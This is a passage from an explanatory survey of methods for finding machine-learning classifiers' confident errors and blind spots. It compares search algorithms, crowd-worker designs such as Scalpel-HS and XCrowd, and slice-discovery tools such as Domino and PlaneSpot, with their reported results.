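Lakkaraju and colleagues had not released their code or data, so Bansal and Weld rebuilt both. The table compares the coverage scores of Bansal and Weld's search, the bandit, and a greedy search that was given every error in advance.

| Dataset | Gain over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's score |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, subjective or objective | 24.1% | 63.1% |
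| Film-review sentences | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 46.4% | 48.3% |

On average, the coverage search reached 60.9% of the all-knowing search's score. Its gains over the bandit are less impressive than they look, because the test used a measure the bandit was not designed to maximise. Bansal and Weld called the bandit's poor performance expected, although they had modified it to pick the input with the highest expected coverage once it had chosen a group. Lakkaraju and colleagues had likewise judged their bandit by the utility it was built to maximise, so neither result shows which search a user should prefer.

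Maurer and Bennette found a more serious problem. They drew 1,000 random pools of 1,000 inputs from each of Bansal and Weld's four datasets and allowed 100 checks per pool. On all four datasets, checking the least confident predictions first gave a higher coverage score than the coverage search did, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. The two studies used different pools and, for the photographs, different networks, which may explain some of the disagreement. But an advantage that depends this much on the set-up is not a strong reason to choose the coverage search.

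Maurer and Bennette traced the problem to the weight c(x) in the formula, which is the confidence of the input being explained, not the error that explains it. The utility therefore rewards errors near confident predictions, even if the errors themselves barely pass the threshold. The weight also makes little difference, because with a threshold of 0.65 the most confident input counts at most 1.54 times (1/0.65) as much as the least confident one. Errors just above the threshold are much easier to find than high-confidence ones, so a search can score well by collecting many of them.

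### Searching for overconfidence

Since even a calibrated classifier makes some errors above the threshold, Maurer and Bennette compare the number of errors found with the number that the confidence scores predict. Their standardized discovery ratio is

SDR = (errors found) / Σ (1 − c(q)), summed over all the inputs checked.

Fifty checks of predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 should find five errors. If they find ten, the ratio of found to expected errors is 2. A ratio of about 1 means the search found only as many errors as the classifier's confidence scores predict.

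Their search borrows from the facility location problem, in which a company decides where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. The errors play the part of the warehouses:

W(Q) = Σ ln(1/(1 − c(q))) − (average distance from an input in the pool to the nearest error found).

The first sum runs over the errors found. An error at a confidence of 0.65 adds 1.05, one at 0.9 adds 2.30, and one at 0.99 adds 4.61. Confidence therefore matters much more than in the coverage formula, and the confidence used is that of the error itself. The second term favours errors that are spread out, but its effect is mostly early in the search, because later errors usually shorten the average distance only a little.

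The search estimates where errors are likely with a logistic regression model trained on the features and confidence scores of the inputs checked so far. Attenberg and colleagues used the same idea when they trained a second model on crowd workers' pages, but the search retrains its model after every check. Until the search has found at least one error and one correct prediction, it has to rely on the classifier's own scores.

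Facility location did about as well as the other three methods (the bandit, the coverage search and checking the least confident predictions first) on the two sets of film sentences, where the classifier was most overconfident just above the threshold. It usually did best on the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where the overconfidence was greatest at higher scores. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the other two. Users cannot know beforehand where a classifier is overconfident, so a method that works in both situations has an advantage.

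The ratio is also imperfect, because it can make a search look very successful when it has found almost nothing. If the model has a confidence of 0.999 in each of 50 checked predictions, the expected number of errors is 0.05, so a single error gives a ratio of 20.

### How easily a prediction changes

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, proposed a search that can target likely errors before it has found any. It measures how much an image must change before the classifier gives it a different label. Confident predictions usually take more change to overturn. If one takes unusually little change for its confidence, the classifier may have relied on something fragile, such as light fur, and ignored contrary evidence, such as a dog's dark nose.

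The procedure has three steps:

1. For each image in the pool, an algorithm starts from a heavily altered version that already gets a different label. It then takes random steps back towards the original while keeping the different label, to find the smallest change that works.
2. A curve fitted to all the results gives the expected change at each level of confidence.
3. The adversarial distance is the actual change minus the expected change. The oracle checks the images with the lowest values first.

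If images with a confidence of 0.9 typically need an average change of 0.010 per pixel, one that needs only 0.004 has an adversarial distance of −0.006 and is among the first to be checked. These steps use no true labels, but they require running the classifier many times on every image.

Bennette and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, with 1,000 runs of 50 checks each. The first was the cat-and-dog collection without black cats. For the second, they trained a classifier on colour photographs of faces and tested it on black-and-white ones. For the third, they deliberately trained a footwear classifier for too long. They recalibrated all three classifiers so that the search would not just expose badly scaled scores.

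On the cat and dog photographs, the search's first 20 checks found about four times as many errors as the confidence scores predicted, and all 50 found more than twice as many. The bandit, the coverage search, random selection and checking the least confident predictions first each found about as many errors as predicted. The classifier showed little overconfidence overall, so average calibration again concealed a blind spot. Many of the errors found were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds. But the search found fewer errors in total than the coverage search, because the predictions it checked were more confident.

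In the same experiment, Bennette and colleagues tested whether searches get stuck in one blind spot. They measured the average distance from each image in the pool to the nearest checked image, and found that all the methods spread their checks about equally. This weakens Bansal and Weld's case against the bandit, whose near-identical tabbies came from an idealised version of it. But the measure covers every image checked, not just the errors, so a search could look all over the pool and still find all its errors in one place. The distances were also based on simplified pixel values, which are a crude guide to whether two photographs show the same kind of mistake.

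### A direct comparison of the searches

In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) extended the method to other numerical data. They trained a neural network to imitate the classifier, then used the imitation to find small changes that would alter the classifier's answer. They compared this version with all the earlier searches on three datasets, using 100 runs of 50 checks from pools of 250 confident predictions. The table shows the average discovery ratios.

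| Dataset | Adversarial distance | Facility location | Bandit, coverage and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | About 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Speech sounds | About 2 | About 2, after a slow start | About 1 or just above |
| Yeast proteins | Highest, but falling | Above 1 | Above 1 |

Adversarial distance did best on all three, although it did not always find the most errors. The classifier was hardly overconfident about the film sentences, so there was little for any search to find. The two leading methods behaved differently on the speech sounds. Facility location took many checks to find its first error, then quickly learned the pattern. Adversarial distance did well from the start but could not improve, because it ranks the pool once and does not use the oracle's answers. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues suggest using adversarial distance to find the first errors and then switching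 to a method that learns from them.

These datasets had only two to ten features each, and the researchers expect the imitation to work less well with many more. They also did not test classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs, which might need a different approach.

### Planted gaps and real ones

Researchers deliberately created the errors in these experiments, except for those caused by the shift from electronics to book reviews. They knew that a blind spot existed and that the pool contained examples of it, so the methods were more likely to succeed than they would be in practice. Some of the gaps may also have suited particular methods. Bansal and Weld reproduced the biased sets of film sentences by training a decision tree and removing all the training sentences on one of its branches. A branch is a short list of conditions on words, the same kind of description that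 descriptive space partitioning looks for. If Lakkaraju and colleagues created their gaps in the same way, the gaps were unusually easy for their method to find.

Confident errors also occur when researchers haven't planted them. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) found them in models that predict which students will succeed in online courses. Their number and type varied from course to course, so a search that works well on one such model may not work as well on another.

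A search also gives no estimate of how many errors remain. If 50 randomly chosen predictions all prove correct, the error rate in the pool is probably below about 6%. The same result from 50 predictions chosen by an algorithm doesn't support that estimate, because the errors may be among the predictions it didn't select. Organisations that want both an estimate and a good chance of finding blind spots need to spend part of their budget on random checks.

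### Similar searches for language models

Recent work applies the same ideas to language models, usually counting all failures and not only confident ones. *ProEval* uses earlier results to predict how likely each question in a pool is to make a model fail, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Among the questions that look likely enough to cause a failure, it picks those with the most uncertain predictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the reasoning questions chosen this way, compared with 17.3% of randomly chosen ones. For mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. The failures were slightly less varied than those from random selection, with diversity scores of 0.54 against 0.59 for reasoning and 0.55 against 0.59 for mathematics.

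*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. The testing tool STELLAR generally found more failures than versions of it modified to seek variety, but the modified versions found more diverse failures. Random testing was often diverse too, but usually found fewer failures. Bansal and Weld's question of whether to prefer many errors or many kinds of error therefore remains open for newer systems.

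Small budgets are a problem for any method that divides inputs into groups. *FailureScope* (2026) considers 25 tests shared among 25 groups. An equal split gives each group one test, but the method needs at least three to estimate a group's failure rate reliably. With so few tests, giving more of them to larger groups works better. With 100 or more, an equal split is slightly better because it does not neglect small groups. The bandit has the same problem in its first round, when it checks one input per group. If a fifth of a group's predictions are wrong, that single check has an 80% chance of finding no error.

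Once people have found a few errors of one kind, they may want to find the rest. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, give the example of GPT-5, which answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. In their method, a person says whether selected examples belong to the same group, or slice, and a small classifier learns to recognise the others. They tested it on online comments grouped by subject or by readers' reactions. For comments that had drawn the reaction "disagree", the best version was 85.8% accurate after 250 labels, about 2% of those available.

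The most effective strategy was uncertainty sampling, which here meant asking about the examples on which the small classifier was least certain. Uncertainty sampling works badly for finding unknown unknowns, but it works here because it uses the uncertainty of the small classifier, which is learning which examples belong to the slice, rather than that of the model that made the errors.

### Concepts that the pool lacks

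Searches that choose from a pool cannot find a concept that is absent from it. If an organisation's unlabelled photographs include no white dogs, no search of them will reveal that the classifier mistakes white dogs for cats. The searches are also restricted to one critical class, so they miss errors among predictions of any other class. A search through confident "cat" predictions cannot find a cat that the classifier has confidently labelled "dog", so finding both kinds of error takes two searches.

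A search can also fail because of the features it uses. *Active Data Discovery* (2022) uses submodular measures, like the coverage utility, to look for unseen classes and slices in unlabelled images. Its main limitation is that familiar and unfamiliar items must be separate in the feature space. If they are mixed, an example of the missing concept looks much like everything else in the pool.

*ProEval* gets around the limits of the pool by using a language model to create new inputs. At first the new questions were too similar to the examples given to the language model, so problems about counting apples led to more problems about counting apples. The researchers therefore used a bandit algorithm to choose topics and had the language model carry the difficulty of the examples over to the chosen topic. One version of this method raised the diversity scores to 0.74 for reasoning and 0.73 for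 mathematics. The failure rate fell to 26% for reasoning but stayed at about 31% for mathematics.

People can also supply the new inputs. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) used a bandit algorithm to decide what kind of example to ask crowd workers for next. On three datasets, their method found unknown unknowns more efficiently than the earlier methods they compared it with.

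## Crowd workers guided by rules, patterns and concepts

Players of Beat the Machine saw only the classifier's answers, so they had to guess what might fool it. Later designs give workers clues about how the classifier decides, such as a rule it seems to follow or a map of the parts of a photograph that influenced its answer. Workers should then waste fewer attempts, and the clues should partly explain the errors they find.

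### Contradicting a rule

Contradict the Machine, the system that Vandenhof and Law built, starts by approximating the classifier with simple rules. It trains a decision tree to separate the inputs that the classifier confidently assigned to the critical class from all the others. Each rule lists a few words that must be present or absent. Vandenhof and Law limit the length of the rules so that people can read them, and no two rules cover the same input. For film reviews, with "positive" as the critical class, a rule might be:

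"best" is present AND "bad" is absent → positive.

A worker receives a review that fits the rule and that the classifier confidently labelled positive. If the review is actually negative, it is an unknown unknown, and the worker reports it. If it is positive, the worker has to rewrite it to be negative while still fitting the rule. An invented example is changing "The best film of the year" to "The best part was the closing credits". A worker who can't think of a suitable change can reject the task.

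A rewritten review always contradicts the rule, but it is an unknown unknown only if the classifier also mislabels it with high confidence. This may not happen, because the rules only approximate the classifier's behavior, and new words such as "credits" might lower its confidence or change its prediction.

Rewriting lets the system get something out of predictions that turn out to be correct. Suppose 10% of the confident predictions under a rule are wrong, workers manage to rewrite 80% of the others, and half of the rewritten texts fool the classifier. The chance of getting an unknown unknown from one request is then

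0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.46,

compared with 0.10 for a search that only checks existing inputs. Each kind of response (reporting, rewriting or rejecting) has a fixed cost, which the system subtracts from the one point it earns for an error.

The system chooses the next rule with a bandit method called Thompson sampling. For each rule, it keeps a probability distribution over how often the rule leads to an error. The distribution is wide when workers have rarely tried the rule and narrows as they try it more. Before each request, the system draws a random value from every distribution and picks the rule with the highest expected utility given those values. A rule with few attempts will sometimes get a high value by chance and be tried again, but this rarely happens to a rule that has failed many times.

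Vandenhof and Law tested the system on Mechanical Turk with 10,000 film reviews, 500,000 Amazon food reviews, and 5,000 text messages, some of them spam. To ensure there were errors to find, they sorted the training data into clusters and discarded one. Its total utility exceeded that of Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit by 67.5% on the film reviews, 32.1% on the food reviews and 68.5% on the text messages.

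Part of these gains came about because the older bandit was limited to its pool. Workers reported many errors already in the pool and also wrote many new ones, but some of the new ones may be sentences no real reviewer would write.

Choosing rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with Thompson sampling. Workers who saw rules did much better than those who saw none on the food reviews and text messages. The rules did not help on the film reviews, probably because they described the classifier badly. Their precision there was 60.7%, so about four in ten inputs that fitted a rule were not confident "positive" predictions.

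### Describing a pattern of errors

A rule covers the classifier's right answers as well as its wrong ones. In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) asked people to focus on the wrong answers and define the patterns they share. Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux (2024), in *XCrowd*, describe the next step as training an "expansion classifier" on the errors people found and using it to search existing data for more. One person's observation can therefore help find many errors without anyone inspecting the whole pool.

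The second classifier may learn too broad a pattern. For example, a pool of confident "cat" predictions might contain 100 white dogs and 400 white cats. If people supply the white dogs as examples of errors and the second classifier learns only "white animal", it will flag all 500 photographs, even though 80% of the predictions are correct. Giving it some white cats as examples of correct predictions would help prevent this.

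People may not be the best at describing patterns either. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) gave the same work to 168 crowd workers and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from 2023. They began with confident errors by two smaller text classifiers, BERT and Llama 2 7B, using the familiar confidence threshold of 0.65. To get more errors, they used software that swaps words or changes letters without altering a text's meaning. After the software replaced "sad" with "dejected" in one gloomy text, a classifier labelled it "positive" with a confidence of 0.94.

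The work had three parts:

1. Propose a reason for the error that would also cover similar errors, for example that the classifier mishandles less common words for ordinary feelings.
2. Propose a different reason why the classifier might fail on the same topic, to reach blind spots that nobody has found yet.
3. Write new examples that fit one of these reasons, with the correct labels.

Lippmann and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on the new examples and counted the confident errors that remained on altered test texts. The table shows the average percentage reduction for each task, calculated from their counts.

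| Task | Examples by people | Examples by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 44 | 28 |
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 19 | 24 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 3 | 19 |
| Average | 22 | 23 |

The averages were almost equal, but the workers' results varied much more between tasks. Several workers did not fully understand the third task, and in one of its four test conditions their examples increased the number of errors by 5%. Workers also had insights that the model missed. One realised that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible verse.

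The workers cost $1,072 and the language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, cost $46 for the same number of descriptions and examples. That model is now old and current ones would probably do at least as well, so paying people to do all of this work is hard to justify for ordinary text. Lippmann and colleagues still see a role for people in high-stakes uses such as suicide prevention and criminal sentencing, where a biased description could do harm.

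### Scalpel-HS and the overlooked oven

Neither approach carries over easily to photographs. Workers would not understand a rule about pixel values, and few could rework a picture. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) instead have workers describe photographs in terms of objects. Their system, Scalpel-HS, compares the concepts a model should use to recognise a scene with those it apparently uses.

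In their main example, a network labels a photograph of a kitchen "conference room". Asked what identifies the scene, people point to the microwave, oven, counter and sink. The areas that most influenced the network contain a chair and the ceiling. Knowing about the chair is only half of the explanation, because plenty of kitchens have chairs and the network could have noticed the oven as well. Scalpel-HS therefore records the error as

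⟨kitchen, −oven, conference room⟩,

which gives the true label, the concept that the network missed, and the wrong label. A plus sign marks a concept that misled the network. For example, ⟨conference room, +sofa, living room⟩ describes a conference room that the network took for a living room because it contained a sofa.

The areas come from a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the network's answer. Scalpel-HS also uses software to list the objects in each photograph and the relations between them, such as "oven in room". This software identified only 33% of objects and 59% of relations correctly in its own tests, so workers have to correct its lists.

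Showing every photograph to workers would be too expensive, so Scalpel-HS selects representatives. It turns each photograph i into a list of numbers fᵢ that combines the appearance of its objects with the meanings of their names. It then looks for the set R of representatives that minimises

Σᵢ min (1 − cos(fᵢ, f_r)), with the minimum taken over all r in R.

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so the formula adds up the distance from every photograph to its closest representative. This resembles the warehouse problem that Maurer and Bennette used, except that the representatives here are photographs for people to examine rather than errors that a search has already found.

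Different workers do the two human tasks. In the "should know" task, they correct the software's list, add missing objects, rate each item's relevance from 1 to 20, and choose the smallest set of items that would identify the scene. In the "really knows" task, they draw boxes around the objects highlighted in the saliency map, name them, and rate their relevance in the same way. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues recruited 300 people for each task through Prolific and paid them $1.15 each, or about $10.25 an hour.

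When the two descriptions of a representative photograph reveal a missed or misleading concept, Scalpel-HS flags every photograph in the same group for which the network's confidence is above a threshold. This relies on the assumption that similar photographs have the same problem.

### How well Scalpel-HS found the errors

The experiments used two networks, ResNet and DenseNet, and photographs of nine kinds of indoor scene from two collections, Places and MIT67. The researchers planted nine faults in the training data. To make a network overlook ovens, they removed the kitchen photographs that contained one. To make it rely too much on beds, they removed beds from every category except "bedroom", so that the network might classify a hospital room with a bed as a bedroom.

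Workers examined 300 photographs from each collection, about 3% of the test photographs from Places and 9% of those from MIT67. The table compares F1 scores with those of the bandit from Lakkaraju and colleagues. False positives are errors that involve a misleading concept, and false negatives involve a missed one.

| Network and collection | False positives: bandit | False positives: Scalpel-HS | False negatives: bandit | False negatives: Scalpel-HS |
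|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Places | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| ResNet, MIT67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet, Places | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The average gain over the bandit is 31%, but the eight gains range from about 3% to 64%. The two smallest gains are both for false negatives on Places. The advantage is therefore least certain for errors like the overlooked oven, which are the kind the "should know" task is designed to explain.

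Sharifi Noorian and colleagues write that Scalpel-HS did best on every measure, but their results contain two exceptions. For ResNet's false negatives on Places, the bandit had higher recall than Scalpel-HS (0.634 against 0.525). For ResNet's false negatives on MIT67, a method that looks for photographs unlike the training data had slightly higher precision than Scalpel-HS (0.663 against 0.653). The second exception may be a copying mistake, because the same figures appear for DenseNet's false positives.

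It is also unclear how many photographs were checked for the bandit. Its precision and recall on ResNet's false negatives in Places imply that it selected at least 490 photographs, more than the 300 that workers examined for Scalpel-HS. The researchers must have given it a larger budget or adapted it to flag photographs that nobody had checked.

Most of the benefit came from using human work at all. With 300 photographs, using both tasks improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% compared with using neither. Adding the "should know" task to the "really knows" task improved both measures by 5%, and it helped precision most when workers had examined few photographs. The experiment did not test the "should know" task alone, so it does not show whether the saliency maps were necessary.

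Scalpel-HS found some planted faults much more easily than others. These are the results for ResNet, with the number of errors each fault caused.

| Planted fault | Errors, Places | F1, Places | Errors, MIT67 | F1, MIT67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person suggests kindergarten | 488 | 0.71 | 158 | 0.56 |
| Bed suggests bedroom | 618 | 0.75 | 545 | 0.47 |
| Chair suggests conference room | 9 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.00 |
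| Oven missed in kitchen | 45 | 0.44 | 330 | 0.54 |
| Sink missed in bathroom | 60 | 0.36 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Wine glass missed in dining room | 162 | 0.67 | 166 | 0.44 |
| Sofa missed in living room | 98 | 1.00 | 76 | 0.62 |
| Woman at table missed in conference room | 16 | 0.13 | 207 | 0.08 |
| Boy wearing shirt missed in kindergarten | 47 | 0.12 | 66 | 0.59 |

The chair caused too few errors for its scores to mean much, but the woman at the table accounts for 207 errors on MIT67, and Scalpel-HS found about 11 of them. One likely reason is that people can recognise a conference room without seeing a woman at a table. A man would do just as well, so workers would have no reason to list the woman as an essential concept. Asking people what a model should know can only uncover gaps in what they consider important, and a network may depend on something else.

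Scalpel-HS also described errors that the researchers had not planted. In one case, a network mistook a hospital room for a bathroom, apparently because the room had a sink and counter. These descriptions are plausible, but they can't be checked against a known cause, as descriptions of the planted faults can.

### Whether saliency maps show what a model used

The "really knows" task depends on the saliency map being right about the network. Scalpel-HS makes its maps with SmoothGrad, which measures how much the score for a label changes when each pixel changes slightly. Because a single measurement is noisy, SmoothGrad averages over n copies of the photograph with random noise added:

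M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂x.

S is the score for the label, x is the photograph, and εₖ is the noise in copy k. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues chose this method because it responds to the network's parameters and highlights fewer irrelevant pixels than other methods. They did not separately test the maps' accuracy.

A map based on small pixel changes can miss an object that the network depends on. Suppose the score for "kitchen" is min(1, e), where e is the evidence for an oven. If a clearly visible oven gives e = 2, slightly changing its pixels leaves the score at 1, so the oven appears dark on the map. A worker reading the map would report that the network ignored the oven, even though covering it would reduce both e and the score to 0. Averaging over noisy copies of the image solves this only if the noise is strong enough to bring e below 1.

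Another difficulty is that a map for the label "conference room" highlights only what affected that label's score. The oven might have raised the "kitchen" score without much affecting the "conference room" score, which could still have been higher because of the chair. The network would then have used the oven but given it too little weight, and more photographs of ovens might help less than photographs of kitchens with chairs.

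Even an accurate map highlights pixels without identifying the concept they represent. If the area around a chair is highlighted, the network may have responded to the chair, its colour, or the carpet behind it. Workers tend to name the object they recognise, so their description may be simpler than the network's actual behaviour.

The planted faults test the maps only indirectly. The good results for beds and sofas would be unlikely if the maps were meaningless, but those results also depend on the object lists, the grouping and the "should know" task. Editing the photograph, as developers could do with Deblinder, is a more direct test. If covering the chair changes the answer from "conference room" to "kitchen", the chair mattered in that photograph, whether or not the map highlights it.

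### The same comparison for text

XCrowd compares what a model should know with what it really knows for relation extraction, the task of working out how two names in a sentence are related. In "The twins, Fred and George, are Percy's younger brothers", the relation is "siblings". Crowd workers first choose the relation, then highlight the words they based their choice on. Two standard tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate which words the model used. LIME repeatedly replaces up to half of the words with a placeholder and records how the prediction changes.

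The workers were reliable when Smirnova and colleagues compared the combined highlighting of three workers with an expert's, with F1 scores of 0.85 on one collection of news sentences and 0.92 on another. These scores are encouraging for the "should know" half of the method, though workers probably agree more easily on the words that show two people are brothers than on the objects that define a room.

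The "really knows" half is harder to judge. The table gives F1 scores for how well the words LIME marked as important matched the workers' words on the first collection, which has 42 types of relation. It also gives scores for a crude rule that ignores the model and counts every word between the two names as important.

| Model | LIME, right predictions | LIME, wrong predictions | Crude rule, right predictions | Crude rule, wrong predictions |
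|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| SpanBERT | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

LIME's words agreed with the workers' much less when the model was wrong, which suggests that the model's wrong answers are linked to bad reasoning. But agreement also fell for the crude rule, which doesn't use the model's reasoning, so part of the fall must come from the sentences themselves. Models make more errors when the two names are separated by a lot of irrelevant text. Some disagreement is also built into the comparison, because LIME explains the relation the model wrongly chose, while the workers explained the one they saw.

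Models can also be right for the wrong reasons. SpanBERT sometimes recognised a cause of death from words giving the date and place, which often appear in the same sentence. A mismatch between a model's concepts and people's therefore does not by itself show that the model has made an error. For example, a kitchen classifier that ignores ovens may still recognise most kitchens by their sinks.

Smirnova and colleagues tried to predict errors on new sentences in two ways. The simpler method flagged a prediction when the words LIME identified as important to it did not resemble any that workers had highlighted for that relation. It caught 83% of PA-LSTM's errors, but only by flagging nearly every prediction. Only 27% of the flagged predictions were wrong, compared with 30% of those flagged at random.

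The other method trained a decision tree on features of the sentence, the model's answer and the explanation. Including the explanation raised precision from 45% to 49% and recall from 36% to 45% for PA-LSTM, with smaller gains for SpanBERT. The explanations therefore contained some useful information about errors, but not enough to find most of them. The test counted all wrong predictions, not only confident ones, so the results for unknown unknowns could differ.

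### Vision–language models in place of the workers

Much of the work in Scalpel-HS is naming objects and deciding which ones belong in a kitchen. Vision–language models can now do a good deal of this. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) finds that recent models describe photographs much as people do but still make mistakes. In one of its examples, a Gemini model noticed a flashlight that an older model had missed, but mistook a wall lamp for a gun. In Scalpel-HS, a mistake like that would put a false concept into the description of an error, and the system would then apply it to a whole group of photographs.

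Models can also sort errors by type. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o assigns each mistake of a smaller vision-language model to one of five categories. Two of these are "object blindness", where the model fails to identify an obvious object, and "prior bias", where the answer would suit a typical scene of that kind but is wrong for this image. The overlooked oven would be an example of object blindness. But GPT-4o classifies only the answer and not the process that led to it, so its categories cannot replace the "really knows" task.

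In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) automate the search. They train an AI agent to draw wrong answers from a vision–language model by asking it about images and adapting the questions to its answers. They argue that people searching by hand tend to notice prominent objects and overlook subtle details, which is also a plausible weakness of the "should know" task. Their method looks for all wrong answers, not only confident ones.

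None of these studies compares a vision–language model with the workers in Scalpel-HS, and the text experiment by Lippmann and colleagues is only indirect evidence that such a model could match them. Jain and colleagues report that vision–language models often fail at counting, spatial relations and viewpoint, which people find easy. If a model that replaces the workers has the same weakness as the model under test, it will leave the missing concept off its list when it describes a photograph, and the comparison will not reveal the problem.

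## Automatic detection of error groups and unfamiliar inputs

Scalpel-HS relies on people to examine photographs and list what a model should have recognized. Other tools automate more of this work. Some group a model's errors, some generate new tests, and some flag unfamiliar inputs while the model is in use. Most studies of these tools count all errors, not just confident ones, so the success rates they report are only a rough guide to how well the tools handle unknown unknowns.

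### Sorting errors into slices

A slice discovery tool needs a trained model and a set of labelled examples that the model was not trained on. The labels show which predictions are wrong, so the tool doesn't have to search for errors as the bandit algorithms do. It looks for what the errors have in common, for example that many are X-rays without a chest drain.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built a tool that does this in three steps:

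1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same for text, so a photograph of a bird and the phrase "a photo of a bird" get similar numbers.
2. **Slice.** A statistical model divides the examples into groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same predicted label.
3. **Describe.** The tool averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase, out of thousands, that best matches the remainder. For a group of white dogs, subtracting the average dog should leave something close to "white".

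The second step fits a mixture model, which treats each example as a random draw from one of several groups. If zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ its predicted label, the fitting procedure maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where j runs over the groups and P(j) is the share of examples in group j. The setting γ determines how much the labels count compared with the embedding.

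Suppose a photograph of an empty sky is labelled "no bird" but the model predicts "bird". Two groups are equally large and fit its embedding equally well. In group A, 95% of the true labels are "no bird" and 90% of the predictions are "bird", while in group B both figures are 50%. At γ = 0, the photograph is equally likely to belong to either group. At γ = 1, the probability that it belongs to group A is (0.95 × 0.90)/(0.95 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50), or 0.77, and at γ = 2 it is 0.92. A higher γ therefore gives groups that contain a single kind of error, but their members may look less alike.

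Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known slice where the model did badly. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare subgroups, some contained examples that broke a misleading correlation, and some had many wrong labels in training. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first-choice phrase correctly named 35% of the rare slices. The right name was among its top ten phrases for 57%, but a developer would have to pick it out from nine wrong or less exact ones.

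For trained photograph classifiers, using CLIP's embeddings instead of the classifier's own internal features recovered slices about 15 points more precisely. This fits what Su and colleagues found, since a network trained on broad categories learns similar features for the subtypes within each category. The gap was much smaller for misleading correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on a chest drain must represent it internally.

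*The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler tool that searches a network's last hidden layer for a compact region with high loss. Loss is the penalty used in training, and it is larger for confident errors. An example at distance r from the centre has weight max(1 − τr², 0), where τ sets the region's size. The search adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss. A minimum total weight, 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, keeps the region from shrinking to a single high-loss example. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

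In a set of Amazon reviews, the search first found a region of reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently labelled negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed this region, because the reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint about a "waste of money" that carried four or five stars.

### Testing the tools on known blind spots

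Tests like Domino's are hard to interpret because a real model also has weaknesses nobody planted, so a tool that misses the planted slice may have found one of those instead. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this problem by generating simple pictures of coloured shapes. They trained networks to detect squares, but gave the wrong labels to all training pictures of certain kinds, such as those with both a square and a circle. The networks were almost always wrong on pictures of these kinds and 99% accurate on the rest, so the researchers knew every blind spot.

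They counted a blind spot as found if the tool's groups covered at least 80% of it, using only groups in which at least 80% of the pictures belonged to that blind spot. They repeated the experiment with real photographs, planting blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%. Their own tool, PlaneSpot, reduces the model's internal features to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and looks for clusters.

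| Tool | Blind spots found, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even with easier thresholds, the best tool found fewer than half of the blind spots in real photographs. All the tools did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, which contain fewer examples. These weaknesses matter in practice because a deployed model probably has many blind spots, and some of them will be narrow.

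With the shapes, only 2–9% of the groups were false findings, but the networks made hardly any errors outside the planted blind spots. The rate for photographs is unknown because nobody has a complete list of a real model's blind spots. Plumb and colleagues also caution that blind spots made with wrong labels may differ from natural ones. They trained their networks to give wrong answers in the planted blind spots, whereas a network missing a concept has had no training on what answer to give.

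### Whether people draw the right conclusions

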